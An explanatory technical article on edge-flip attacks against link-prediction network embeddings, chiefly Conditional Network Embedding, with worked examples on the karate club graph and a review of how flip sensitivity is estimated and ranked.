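# Edge-flip attacks on network embeddings: how changing one link alters predicted link probabilities

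## What is an edge flip, and how does a network embedding predict links?

An edge-flip attack adds or deletes links in a network to change the output of a program that predicts links. It can change predictions even for people whose own links were not altered. Link predictors suggest friends on social networks, recommend products to shoppers and propose pairs of proteins that may interact. Research on attacking link predictors that learn their own description of a network grew rapidly around 2018, a few years after other researchers showed that tiny changes to an image could fool an image classifier.

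### The graph and the flip

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of links (or edges), each joining two nodes. A common example in this literature is the graph of friendships in a university karate club, which the anthropologist Wayne Zachary published in 1977. Its 34 nodes are the club's members and its 78 links are their friendships. Member 34 has the most friends (17), followed by member 1 (16), but the two are not friends with each other. Member 12's only friend is member 1.

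A computer can store the club as an adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every member. The entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if members i and j are friends and 0 if they are not. The 34 members form 561 pairs, so the table holds 78 ones and 483 zeros if each pair is counted once.

An edge flip changes one of those entries from 0 to 1, which adds a link, or from 1 to 0, which removes one. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) write this as a′ᵢⱼ = 1 − aᵢⱼ in *Adversarial Robustness of Probabilistic Network Embedding for Link Prediction*. The club therefore has 561 possible flips. The attacker's budget is the maximum number of flips allowed. The number of choices grows quickly with the budget, and a budget of two already allows 157,080 different pairs of flips.

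Link prediction is the task of identifying which pairs of nodes with no recorded link are in fact linked or are likely to become linked. To test a method, researchers hide links they know about. Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, removed half the edges of a network at random while keeping it connected, drew an equal number of pairs that had no link in the original network, and measured how well each method distinguished the removed edges from the unlinked pairs.

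### Similarity scores

The oldest predictors need no training. They score a pair of people from the friends each one has, and a higher score means a link is more likely. Grover and Leskovec list four common scores. The table gives them for two unlinked pairs in the karate club, members 1 and 34 and members 15 and 16, and then for 1 and 34 again after one flip deletes the friendship between 20 and 34.

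| Score | What it computes | 1 and 34 | 15 and 16 | 1 and 34 after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | number of shared friends | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Jaccard coefficient | shared friends divided by all friends of either | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Adamic-Adar | sum, over shared friends, of 1 / ln(that friend's number of friends) | 2.71 | 0.76 | 1.80 |
| Preferential attachment | one number of friends times the other | 272 | 4 | 256 |

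The scores rank the two pairs differently. Members 15 and 16 each have only two friends, and they are the same two, so their Jaccard score is a perfect 1. The other three scores are higher for the two popular members, 1 and 34. The effect of an attack on these scores can be traced by hand. Member 20 was one of the four friends that 1 and 34 shared, so removing that link leaves them with three.

### Network embeddings

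A network embedding uses learned coordinates instead of the hand-written formula. Each node gets a short vector, typically 8 to 128 numbers, and training adjusts the vectors until they reflect the graph's links.

*DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) borrows its training method from language modelling. It starts at a node, steps to a random neighbour, then to a random neighbour of that node, and so on, and treats the resulting sequence of nodes as a sentence. Training then adjusts each node's vector so that it predicts which nodes appear nearby in the walks, and nodes with similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Later work showed that this amounts to factorizing a certain matrix. *node2vec* (Grover and Leskovec) uses the same method but biases the walk with two parameters. One sets how readily the walk doubles back, and the other sets how far it strays from where it was.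 *LINE* (Tang, Qu and colleagues, 2015) does not use long walks. It places two nodes close together if they share a link (first-order proximity) and, separately, if they share neighbours (second-order proximity).

DeepWalk and node2vec produce general-purpose vectors, not a probability that members 15 and 16 are friends. Someone has to add a step that turns two vectors into a prediction. Grover and Leskovec multiplied the two vectors entry by entry and trained a classifier on the products, using known links and non-links. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, used the cosine similarity of the two vectors instead. LINE is a partial exception, since its first-order half contains a formula that maps two vectors to a number between 0 and 1.

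At least in the 2010s, whether embeddings beat the simple scores depended on the graph and on who ran the test. The usual measure is AUC, which shows how well a predictor ranks true links above non-links; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On a Facebook graph of 4,039 users, Grover and Leskovec reported an AUC of 0.81 for common neighbours and up to 0.97 for node2vec. *Conditional Network Embeddings* (Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie, 2018) tested the same methods on the same graph, also hiding half the links, and reported 0.97 for common neighbours and 0.99 for node2vec. On a network of bloggers, it reported 0.95 for preferential attachment and 0.73 for node2vec.

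### Conditional Network Embedding

Conditional Network Embedding (CNE), the method Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie proposed in that paper, has a built-in link probability that combines two pieces of information about a pair of nodes.

The first is a prior probability p₀ that the two are linked, computed without using their vectors. The simplest prior gives every pair the overall density of the graph, which for the karate club is 78/561, or about 14%. A finer prior also uses each node's number of links, so the pair of members 1 and 34 starts with a higher probability than a pair involving member 12. With this prior, popular nodes no longer have to be in the middle of the map just to be near everybody.

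The second piece is the distance d between the two vectors. CNE assumes that distances between linked nodes follow a half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, with spread σ₁. Distances between unlinked nodes follow another half-normal with a larger spread σ₂, so short distances are more typical of links and long ones of non-links. (Treating the distances as independent of one another is a simplification, because three points in space must obey the triangle inequality. The link probabilities that come out are still proper probabilities.)

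Bayes' rule puts the pieces together. The odds of a link equal the prior odds times the ratio of the two half-normal densities at distance d:

p / (1 − p) = [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] × (σ₂/σ₁) × exp(−(γ/2) d²), where γ = 1/σ₁² − 1/σ₂²

Taking logarithms gives the form that makes CNE easy to analyse:

log-odds of a link = constant − (γ/2) d²

The constant is ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + ln(σ₂/σ₁), which varies between pairs only through the prior p₀. Kang and colleagues fixed σ₁ at 1, which only sets the scale of the map, and used σ₂ = 2 in their link-prediction tests, so γ = 0.75.

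With those settings and the 14% density prior, two karate club members whose vectors coincide have a link probability of 24%. The probability falls to 18% at distance 1, 7% at distance 2, and about 1% at distance 3. It is above the prior at distances below about 1.36, where the two bell curves cross, and below the prior at larger distances. Even at distance zero, the odds can grow by no more than a factor of σ₂/σ₁, so 24% is the highest probability any pair in the club can have under this plain prior. A larger σ₂ raises that maximum, to 71% with σ₂ = 15, a value chosen for drawing two-dimensional maps.

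To find the vectors, CNE maximizes the probability of the whole observed graph, which is the product of p over all linked pairs and 1 − p over all unlinked ones. At the best embedding every node i satisfies a balance condition, which Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie (2019), in *ExplaiNE*, write, up to the factor γ, as:

Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)(pᵢⱼ − aᵢⱼ) = 0

Here xᵢ is the vector of node i and the sum runs over all other nodes. Each friend pulls i towards itself, and pulls harder the less likely the model thinks the friendship is. Each non-friend pushes i away, and pushes harder the more likely the model thinks a link is. The vectors settle where the forces cancel. An edge flip changes one of the a's, which turns a pull into a push or the reverse, and the vectors have to settle again. (It also nudges the prior a little, since that too comes from the graph.)

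Chen and colleagues chose CNE to study edge flips because it computes link probabilities directly from the fitted model. Any change in a prediction can be traced through a differentiable formula to a change in distance or prior. With DeepWalk and a classifier, a flip changes the vectors and the classifier must be retrained on them, so it is harder to tell which of the two changed the prediction. However, CNE uses first-order proximity, so walk-based embeddings may behave differently under attack.

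### Graph neural networks

The third family of predictors computes a node's vector afresh from the graph each time. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, describe the standard layer:

H′ = σ(D^(−½) Ã D^(−½) H W)

H holds the nodes' current vectors, one per row, and starts as the nodes' features, such as a member's age. Ã is the adjacency matrix with every node also linked to itself, and D holds each node's number of links in Ã. Multiplying these matrices mixes each node's vector with those of its neighbours, with less weight on neighbours who have many links. W is a matrix of trained weights, the same for every node, and σ here is a simple nonlinear function, unrelated to CNE's spreads. After two layers, a member's vector depends on friends of friends. As with DeepWalk, predicting links takes an added step, in which a link predictor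 scores each pair of nodes by combining their final vectors.

### Poisoning and evasion

In a poisoning attack, the attacker flips edges in the graph before the model trains on it. In an evasion attack, the attacker flips edges in the input graph after training, while the model's parameters stay fixed.

A graph neural network can face either evasion or poisoning attacks. Its weights W are separate from any particular graph, so an operator can train it once and then apply it to a graph that an attacker has since altered. In a network embedding, the parameters are the node vectors themselves, stored in a table with one row per node, and they describe only the graph they were trained on. If somebody flips an edge and nobody retrains the embedding, the table and the predictions stay the same. The flip takes effect only once the model learns from the altered graph, so the attack is poisoning.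 Perozzi and colleagues point out that DeepWalk can be updated for small changes by running new walks in the affected region instead of starting over, but this is still training.

Poisoning is the harder problem for the attacker. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018) describes it as a nested optimization, in which the attacker looks for the flips that do the most damage after the model has been trained on the flipped graph. Zügner and colleagues argue that even graph neural networks are often exposed to poisoning in practice, because many train on the same graph for which they make predictions.

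### Direct and indirect attacks, and who makes them

The target pair is the pair of nodes whose predicted link the attacker wants to change. Sun and colleagues call an attack direct if it flips only edges that touch a node of the target pair, and indirect if it flips only edges that touch neither. Suppose the target pair in the karate club is members 1 and 34, and the attacker may not flip that pair itself. There are 64 direct flips, such as deleting the friendship between members 20 and 34, and 496 indirect flips, such as adding one between members 20 and 33.

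No indirect flip can change the common-neighbours score of members 1 and 34, because that score depends only on who their own friends are. Some indirect flips can change the Adamic-Adar score. For example, if 20 and 33 become friends, member 20 counts for less as a shared friend, and the score drops from 2.71 to 2.52. In an embedding, every vector depends on others, so in principle any of the 496 indirect flips can change the prediction, if only slightly.

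Indirect attacks matter because attackers seldom control the accounts they want to affect. Zügner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the prediction for another account that the fraudster can't control. Some manipulation of this sort is old and can be planned without machine learning. Bojchevski and Günnemann mention fake followers, farms of web pages that exist only to link to one another, and "Sybil" attacks, in which one person runs many false identities.

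An attacker may want to lower or raise a predicted link probability. Two people who want to keep a relationship private can leave it off a social network, but a good link predictor may infer it anyway, so they have a reason to alter other links until the predicted probability falls. Sun and colleagues note that in a graph of shoppers and products, a producer may try to raise the predicted probability of a link between a product and the users it hopes to reach. Chen and colleagues add that an attacker may want to steer public opinion, since links on a social network determine which sources a group of people sees. They also see a use for investigators, who might want to find connections that members of a criminal network have deliberately hidden.

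## How does one flipped edge change the predicted probability of another pair?

In CNE, flipping the edge between nodes i and j changes the predicted probability of a link between i and another node l, because the flip moves i and so changes its distance to l. Formulas for the movement and the resulting change in probability give an estimate of the effect's size without retraining. The calculation is simplest if every node except i stays fixed and the prior does not change.

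### From the flip to the new probability

The starting point is the balance condition for node i, now with the factor γ included:

Fᵢ = γ Σₗ (pᵢₗ − aᵢₗ)(xᵢ − xₗ) = 0

Fᵢ is the gradient of CNE's log-probability with respect to xᵢ. It points in the direction in which moving i would improve the fit fastest, so it acts like a net force on the node. Adding a link between i and j changes aᵢⱼ from 0 to 1. Only one term of the sum contains aᵢⱼ, so Fᵢ changes by γ(xⱼ − xᵢ), a pull on i towards j that is stronger the farther apart they are. This change does not depend on the link's predicted probability pᵢⱼ, because the flip removes a push proportional to pᵢⱼ and adds a pull proportional to 1 − pᵢⱼ. Deleting a link produces the same force in the opposite direction.

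Node i gives way to this force until the others balance it again. How far it goes depends on how quickly the balance changes as i moves, which is what the Hessian measures. The Hessian Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability with respect to xᵢ (it has nothing to do with the H in the graph neural network layer):

Hᵢ = γ Σₗ (pᵢₗ − aᵢₗ) I − γ² Σₗ pᵢₗ(1 − pᵢₗ)(xᵢ − xₗ)(xᵢ − xₗ)ᵀ

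I is the identity matrix. If each vector has 8 numbers, Hᵢ is an 8 by 8 matrix. At a proper maximum −Hᵢ is positive in every direction, and it works as a stiffness. The implicit function theorem, a standard result of calculus, guarantees that the balance point shifts smoothly as aᵢⱼ varies, provided Hᵢ has an inverse. It also gives the rate, which is force divided by stiffness:

∂xᵢ/∂aᵢⱼ = (−Hᵢ)⁻¹ γ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

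The last step goes from the movement to the probability. CNE's log-odds fall with the square of the distance, so the derivative of pᵢₗ with respect to xᵢ is −γ pᵢₗ(1 − pᵢₗ)(xᵢ − xₗ). Multiplying the two derivatives gives

∂pᵢₗ/∂aᵢⱼ = γ² pᵢₗ(1 − pᵢₗ) (xᵢ − xₗ)ᵀ (−Hᵢ)⁻¹ (xᵢ − xⱼ)

This is equation 11 of Chen and colleagues, with the terms rearranged. They use it to estimate how much damage a flip does.

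Kang and colleagues had used the same gradient two years earlier, in *ExplaiNE*, to explain predictions. One way to explain why a site recommends a person or a film is to name the existing links whose weakening would most reduce the predicted probability. In a network of film ratings, CNE's top recommendation for one user was *Batman*. The user's links that best explained it were to *Supercop* and then *Batman Forever*, although CNE had no information about titles or genres. An attacker who wants to lower a predicted probability can use the same list to choose which links to delete.

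*ExplaiNE* also tests the assumption that only i moves. The exact calculation lets every vector move, which requires a Hessian for the whole graph. On a network of 796 characters from the *Game of Thrones* books, with eight-dimensional vectors, it took about 25 minutes to explain one prediction, while the shortcut took about a millisecond. With two-dimensional vectors, the two methods picked the same top explanation for all 796 characters and the same top five for 789 of them. The only candidate explanations were each character's own links, so the test doesn't cover flips elsewhere in the graph.

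### Which predictions rise and which fall

Without the Hessian, the formula reduces to the inner product of two vectors, one from i to l and the other from i to j. It is positive when l and j lie on the same side of i and negative when they lie on opposite sides. Adding a link to j therefore raises i's probability of linking to nodes in j's direction and lowers it for nodes in the opposite direction. Deleting the link does the reverse. If i moves only a small distance, its probability of linking to nodes at right angles to the movement hardly changes.

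The factor pᵢₗ(1 − pᵢₗ) scales the effect of a given movement of node i on the predicted probability pᵢₗ. It is 0.25 when pᵢₗ is 50% and about 0.01 when pᵢₗ is 1% or 99%. If node l is very far from i, the vector between them is long, but pᵢₗ is near zero, so the prediction barely changes. Flipping one of i's links changes pᵢₗ most when pᵢₗ is near 50% and node l lies in line with i's movement.

In a one-dimensional embedding, the Hessian is a single number and can only scale the effect. In two or more dimensions, it can also turn the movement away from j. The first term of Hᵢ is the same in all directions, but the second makes i move less in directions where it has many undecided pairs. Kang and colleagues describe this as a change of metric that reduces the effect in those directions.

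Suppose i sits at the origin and is four times as stiff vertically as horizontally. A new link to j at (1, 1) pulls i diagonally, but i moves in the direction (1, 0.25), which is mostly sideways. Now take a node l at (−1, 2). Seen from i, the angle between l and the direction of movement is about 103 degrees, so i moves away from l and the predicted probability of a link between them falls. An attacker who looked only at a map of the embedding would expect it to rise, because the angle between l and j is only about 72 degrees.

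### A worked example on a line

Node i sits at 0 on a line, and four other nodes are fixed at −2, −1, +1 and +2. Node i has links to the nodes at −1 and +1 but not to those at −2 and +2. The spreads are σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 2, so γ = 0.75. The log-odds of a link at distance d are 0.875 − 0.375d², which corresponds to a prior of about 55%. The link probability is therefore 0.62 at distance 1 and 0.35 at distance 2. The arrangement is symmetrical, so the forces on i cancel and 0 is its best position.

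In units of γ, a new link between i and the node at +2 pulls i with a force of 2 (the distance between them), and the stiffness of i is 1.77. The gradient estimate of i's new position is therefore 2/1.77 = 1.13, but the forces actually balance at 0.73.

| Node | Probability before | Gradient's estimate | Probability after re-optimizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.35 | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
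| +1 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| +2 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The gradient correctly predicts the sign of all four changes. The nodes on the left lose probability and those on the right gain it. Most of the predicted sizes are wrong, though, and the gradient gives a probability of −0.04, which is impossible.

The estimate contains two errors, the first of which is in the position of i. A link in CNE pulls like a spring, with a force that weakens as i approaches its new neighbor. The gradient uses the new spring's force at its original length and leaves out its stiffness, so it overestimates how far i moves. Adding that stiffness, which is 1 in these units, brings the total to 2.77 and the estimated position to 2/2.77 = 0.72, close to the true 0.73.

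The second error is in the probability. The probability curve flattens out as it approaches 0, but the gradient extends it as a straight line that crosses below 0. This error causes the impossible value. The wrong position doesn't, because even at 1.13, CNE's own formula would give a probability of 0.06 with the node at −2.

Deleting a link produces the opposite error. If the link between i and the node at +1 is deleted from the original arrangement, the gradient predicts that i moves to −0.56, but it moves to −1.63, almost three times as far. The deletion removes a spring that helped hold i in place, so i moves more easily than the old Hessian indicates. The predicted probability of a link between i and the node at +1 falls from 0.62 to 0.15, while the gradient gives 0.52. Updating the stiffness helps less this time and puts i at −1.29.

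Node i also moves past the node at −1, so the gradient can get a sign wrong even on a line. A node at −0.5 would start 0.5 from i and end about 1.1 away, so its probability of linking to i would fall (ignoring the forces that such a node would itself exert), whereas the gradient predicts a rise for every node to the left of 0.

### Why a whole flip is not a small change

The gradient accurately measures the effect of a slight change in aᵢⱼ. If the link from i to +2 had a strength of 0.1 instead of 1, the gradient would put i at 0.113, and the true position would be 0.107. But an attacker who adds a link to an ordinary graph changes the entry from 0 to 1 in one step. In the example, i moves at a rate of 1.13 per unit of link strength when the strength is 0, but only 0.48 when it is 1.

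Ordinary gradient methods deal with curvature by taking smaller steps, which is impossible here because a flip has a fixed length. *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) includes a proposition that choosing flips by their gradients does not guarantee that any flip will move the attacker's objective the right way. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) proposes a partial fix, which is to sample the gradient along the change for a short list of promising edges instead of computing it only at the start. In the example, averaging the rate of movement over the whole step from 0 to 1 gives exactly 0.73, as long as i follows the same balance point all the way. This takes more computation for each candidate edge.

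The effect of several flips is harder to predict, because each flip changes the effect of the next. *EvA* (2025), which attacks graph neural networks that classify nodes, searched CoraML, a network of scientific papers and their citations, and found several cases of two kinds for each node. In some, a single flip changed the model's loss in the opposite direction from the one its gradient predicted. In others, two flips that each moved the loss in one direction moved it in the opposite direction when made together.

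Gradients can still be useful for choosing a single flip despite these errors. In the same work, a standard gradient attack did better than *EvA*'s evolutionary search when the budget was one flip, but the search did better with two or more. With up to ten flips per node, the gradient attack failed to change the predicted class of 16 nodes and the search failed on 2. The networks and the task differ from CNE's, but we would expect this pattern from the example, since errors in the estimated sizes of the effects can leave the ranking of single flips intact while making the estimated total for many flips inaccurate.

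*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inverse-Hessian calculation, under the name of influence functions. It splits the effect of an edge flip into the shift in the trained weights and the change in which nodes' vectors the network mixes together. The second effect occurs even if the weights stay the same. It has no counterpart in CNE, because the graph affects CNE's predictions only through training and the prior.

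On Cora, another citation network, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of single flips was 0.95. It was still 0.84 with 100 links added at once. The estimates became less accurate as the number of flips grew, which Heo and colleagues attribute to the first-order approximation. They measured the actual effects by fine-tuning the original model with a penalty for moving far from its old weights, so retraining from scratch could give larger differences.

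CNE's objective can have many local maxima, and Kang and colleagues warn that adding or removing one link can change the best embedding entirely, even if training starts from the old one. They therefore preferred to use an infinitesimal change, which gives a stable explanation. An attack, however, depends on the model the operator has after retraining. If retraining reaches a different maximum, calculations based on the old one will not predict the result.

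### What happens when every node can move

So far only i has moved. Under that assumption, a flip between i and j can change only predictions that involve i or j, so every indirect attack has an effect of exactly zero. For the target pair of members 1 and 34 in the karate club, equation 11 would give all 496 indirect flips the same score. This happens because of the approximation. Chen and colleagues also give the full version, which covers any pair of nodes and any flip.

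In the full version, a new link pulls i towards j and j towards i with equal force. Both move, which upsets the balance of the nodes around them, and those nodes move too. The strength of the coupling between two nodes k and l is

Cₖₗ = γ(aₖₗ − pₖₗ) I + γ² pₖₗ(1 − pₖₗ)(xₖ − xₗ)(xₖ − xₗ)ᵀ

These are the same terms that make up the stiffness, and the stiffness of a node is exactly the sum of its couplings to all the others. It follows that, for small changes, a node that the flip does not touch moves by a weighted average of everybody else's movements, with the couplings as weights. If a node has ten equal couplings and one of its partners moves by 1 while the other nine stay still, the node moves by 0.1. A node with only one or two strong couplings tends to follow its partners. (A weight can also be negative, for an unlinked pair that sits close together, and then the two shift in opposite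 directions.)

Chen and colleagues embedded the karate club network in two dimensions and added a link between members 6 and 30, who belong to different factions. Member 17, whose only friends are 6 and 7, moved towards the other faction along with the rest of that end of the map. The predicted probabilities of many links between the factions rose from almost zero to a noticeable level. Deleting the friendship between 1 and 32 shifted several members near the boundary, including 3 and 10. The whole map also rotated, but this did not affect the predictions, which depend only on distances.

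Influence usually fades with distance because each step passes on only a share of the movement. With the plain 14% prior for the karate club, the coupling along the line between two members is about 0.70 for friends at distance 1 and about 0.007 for non-friends at distance 4. A small movement therefore travels mostly along links and short distances, and shrinks as it spreads over more nodes.

*Exponential Decay of Sensitivity in Graph-Structured Nonlinear Programs* (Shin, Anitescu and Zavala, 2021) proves a related result for optimization problems, such as the control of energy networks, in which each node's part of the objective depends only on the node and its neighbours. If the data at one node change slightly, the effect on the solution at another node is at most a constant times a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of links between them. The proof writes the inverse of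 the Hessian as a sum of powers of a sparse matrix. Each further power reaches only a few links farther and is smaller than the one before, so a distant node is affected only by the small late terms.

CNE only roughly meets the theorem's conditions. Every pair of nodes is coupled, and although most couplings are tiny, a large graph has many of them. The Hessian of the whole graph also has no ordinary inverse, because Kang and colleagues designed CNE so that shifting or rotating the whole embedding doesn't change the predicted probabilities. *ExplaiNE* uses the pseudo-inverse instead.

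The guarantee is also weak over short distances. In the version that Shin and colleagues derive for these problems, the bound does not shrink over the first four links, and the longest shortest path in the karate club is only five. After that, the rate depends on how much stiffer the stiffest direction is than the softest. If it is twice as stiff, each further stage multiplies the bound by 0.6. If it is ten times as stiff, the multiplier is 0.98. The theorem gives a reason to expect the effect of a flip to fade with distance in large sparse graphs, but it can't be used to estimate how fast the effect fades in CNE.

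Measurements on CNE show the same pattern. In the *Game of Thrones* network, Kang and colleagues sampled 100 characters and calculated how the probability of each character's top predicted link would respond to changes in different pairs. The derivative averaged 0.005 for pairs that included the character and almost exactly zero for randomly chosen pairs that didn't. Positive and negative values could cancel in an average, but the spread of the values was also nearly 300 times smaller for the pairs that excluded the character. Since those pairs were chosen at random, a well-chosen indirect flip could still have a much larger effect than these averages.

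Chen and colleagues found that letting only the two end nodes move gave nearly the same ranking of flips as re-embedding the whole graph. The agreement was closer on their networks of about 300 or more nodes than on their 105-node network, and they concluded that the effect of a flip becomes more local as the network grows. Their measure adds up the changes over all pairs, so the two rankings can agree well even if the estimate for a particular distant pair is poor.

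The flip's effect on the prior does not fade with distance in the same way. If the prior for every pair is the graph's overall density, adding one friendship to the karate club raises the prior odds of all 561 pairs by about 1.5%. This raises a probability of 18% by about 0.2 percentage points, wherever the pair is in the graph. The shift would be much smaller in a larger network. A prior based on each node's number of links changes mainly for pairs that include i or j.

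## How can every possible flip be scored, and which ones matter most?

An attacker who can make only one flip wants the most damaging one, and a defender wants to know which links to check first, so both need a score for every possible flip. The gradient in the previous section gives the change in one predicted probability, but a single flip can change hundreds of them. Chen and colleagues combine all these changes into one number, the sensitivity of the flip.

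### The sensitivity of a flip

To find the sensitivity of the flip between i and j, train CNE on the original graph and record the predicted probability of every pair. Then flip the edge, train again and record the probabilities again. If p is a pair's probability before the flip and q its probability afterwards, the sensitivity is

s(i, j) = Σ [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of nodes. This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if no probability changes and positive otherwise. If you drew random graphs from the original model's probabilities, s(i, j) is how much lower their log-probability would be, on average, under the retrained model.

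In the example with five nodes on a line, a new link from i to the node at +2 lowered the probability of a link between i and the node at −2 from 0.35 to 0.13. That change contributes 0.16 to the sensitivity, while the rise from 0.62 to 0.70 for the node at +1 contributes only 0.014. The four contributions sum to 0.34.

Rises and falls in predicted probability both add to the damage score, so they don't cancel, but they don't count equally. A fall from 0.35 to 0.02 adds 0.73, while an equally large rise, from 0.35 to 0.68, adds 0.23. The score doesn't depend on whether a prediction was right. Chen and colleagues trained on the whole graph and hid no links for testing, so their scores measure how far a flip moves the predictions, not how much less accurate it makes them.

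### Three ways to compute it

The direct way to score every flip is to retrain the whole embedding after each one. Chen and colleagues call this re-embedding and treat its result as the truth.

Retraining only the vectors of i and j, and keeping the others fixed, takes less computation. In a graph of n nodes, a flip can then change the predicted probabilities of only the 2n − 3 pairs that include i or j. For a network of 1,222 nodes, that is 2,441 of 746,031 pairs.

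The method that takes the least computation is a formula that needs no retraining. It approximates the sensitivity by a Taylor series, which estimates a function near a known point from its derivatives there. The first-order term is zero because the KL divergence is smallest when nothing has changed, and a smooth curve is flat at its lowest point. For one pair, the derivative of the divergence with respect to q is (q − p)/[q(1 − q)], which is zero when q = p. The formula therefore uses the second-order term. *Virtual Adversarial Training*, a method that trains classifiers to give steady outputs when their inputs change slightly, does the same for the same reason, as its 2017 paper explains.

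The second derivative at q = p is 1/[p(1 − p)]. Half of that times the square of the change in p gives the pair's contribution, and the sum over all pairs is the closed form:

s̃(i, j) = ½ Σ (∂p/∂aᵢⱼ)² / [p(1 − p)]

The only new quantity is ∂p/∂aᵢⱼ, the gradient from the previous section. The curvature of p as the link is strengthened has no effect at this order, because the divergence has zero slope at the starting point.

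In CNE, a pair with a link probability of 50% counts about 25 times as much as a pair at 1% for the same change in log-odds, despite the division by p(1 − p). The gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which is squared, so one factor remains after the division. The score is therefore half the sum of p(1 − p) times the squared change in log-odds.

Chen and colleagues use the version of the gradient in which only i and j can move. The exact version needs the Hessian of the whole graph, which has 9,776 rows and columns for 1,222 nodes with vectors of eight numbers. They didn't test the exact version because on large networks it can take more computation than retraining.

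### The closed form on the line example

The closed form gives 0.82 for the new link between i and the node at +2, more than twice the true 0.34, because the gradient moves i too far.

Overestimating every flip by the same factor would not change their order, but in this example the closed form overestimates the addition and underestimates the deletion. Deleting the link between i and the node at +1 has a true sensitivity of 1.62, while the closed form gives 0.21. The deletion is almost five times as damaging as the addition, yet the closed form scores the addition four times as high.

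Updating the stiffness, as in the previous section, corrects most of this. The estimate is then one step of Newton's method on the altered graph.

| Flip | Retraining | Closed form | Closed form with updated stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the link from i to +2 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Delete the link from i to +1 | 1.62 | 0.21 | 1.08 |

The updated version corrects the ranking here with almost no extra computation. Chen and colleagues did not test it, and it would probably fail for a node about to lose its only link, because the stiffness it divides by would be zero or close to it.

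The example is extreme because i has only two links and the deletion removes one. In a real network with ten or twenty links per node, one flip changes the stiffness much less. Experiments are needed to determine whether the plain closed form can rank flips in such networks.

### Tests on five networks

Chen and colleagues compared the rankings on five networks, using vectors of eight numbers:

- Polbooks: 105 books about US politics, linked if Amazon customers often bought them together
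- C. elegans: the neurons of a roundworm
- USAir: airports linked by airline routes
- MP: Twitter friendships among members of the UK Parliament in April 2019
- Polblogs: US political blogs linked by hyperlinks

They scored each ranking by normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from web search research. It multiplies each flip's true sensitivity by a weight that shrinks with the flip's position in the approximate ranking, then adds up the products. Dividing this sum by the sum for the perfect order gives a score of at most 1. The usual weight for position r is 1/log(1 + r).

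| Network | Nodes | Links per node | NDCG, partial re-embedding | NDCG, closed form | Seconds per flip: full / partial / closed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polbooks | 105 | 8 | 0.9691 | 0.9700 | 0.89 / 0.12 / 0.0001 |
| C. elegans | 297 | 14 | 0.9977 | 0.9880 | 2.8 / 0.57 / 0.0005 |
| USAir | 332 | 13 | 0.9902 | 0.9697 | 6.2 / 0.78 / 0.0004 |
| MP | 567 | 175 | 0.9985 | 0.9961 | 8.5 / 2.3 / 0.0012 |
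| Polblogs | 1,222 | 27 | 0.9962 | 0.9897 | 45 / 28 / 0.0012 |

The closed form is fast enough to score every flip. Polblogs has 746,031 possible flips. Scoring them one after another at the speeds in the table would take about 13 months with full re-embedding, about 8 months with partial re-embedding and about 15 minutes with the closed form. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they re-embedded Polblogs for every flip or only for a sample.

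The NDCG scores are close to 1, but even a bad ranking can score high. For three flips with true sensitivities 3, 2 and 1, listing them in exactly the wrong order still scores 0.79. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, prove that with the usual weights the score of every ranking approaches 1 as the list grows. They also prove that NDCG can still identify the better of two substantially different rankings, so it is more useful for comparing methods than for judging how good one of them is.

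If the true sensitivities fell evenly from the highest value to zero, a random order would score about 0.92 on the 5,460 flips of Polbooks and about 0.96 on those of Polblogs. More lopsided sensitivities would lower both figures. Chen and colleagues checked their scores against 1,000 random orders and got a p-value of 0.0 on every network, so the closed form does carry information about the order. But because a random order could also score high, a score of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, and some of the improvement on larger networks may come from their longer lists of flips.

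NDCG over a full list also barely measures accuracy at the top, which matters most to an attacker. With 5,460 flips, the first ten positions carry less than 1% of the total weight. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the ten worst flips the closed form found. A cautious attacker or defender could use the closed form to draw up a shortlist and re-embed only those flips. Re-embedding a thousand flips on Polblogs would take about 13 hours. Since the closed form can underrate deletions, it would be sensible to shortlist deletions and additions separately.

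The table also suggests where the errors come from. On Polbooks, partial re-embedding scored no better than the closed form, so most of the closed form's error there came from holding the other nodes fixed. On the other four networks, partial re-embedding scored higher, so the gradient added errors of its own. The closed form did worst on Polbooks and USAir, which have the fewest links per node, and best on MP, which has by far the most. This fits the line example, where the problem was a node with too few links to hold it in place, but five networks are too few to be sure.

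### The most sensitive flips in the karate club

Chen and colleagues used two-dimensional vectors in their two case studies so that they could draw the maps. For the karate club, they computed the sensitivities by full re-embedding.

The most sensitive flip in the club, with a score of 12.30, deletes the friendship between members 1 and 12, which leaves member 12 with no friends. Chen and colleagues set this kind of flip aside because it is obvious and easy to detect. The score may also mean little. Without a friendship to keep member 12's vector near the others, the model can always improve its fit by moving that vector farther out, so the size of the change probably depends partly on when training stops.

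The next four flips all involve members of opposite factions. Deleting the friendship between 1 and 32 scores 2.52, and deleting the one between 20 and 34 scores 1.96. Adding a friendship between 6 and 30, or between 7 and 30, scores 1.75.

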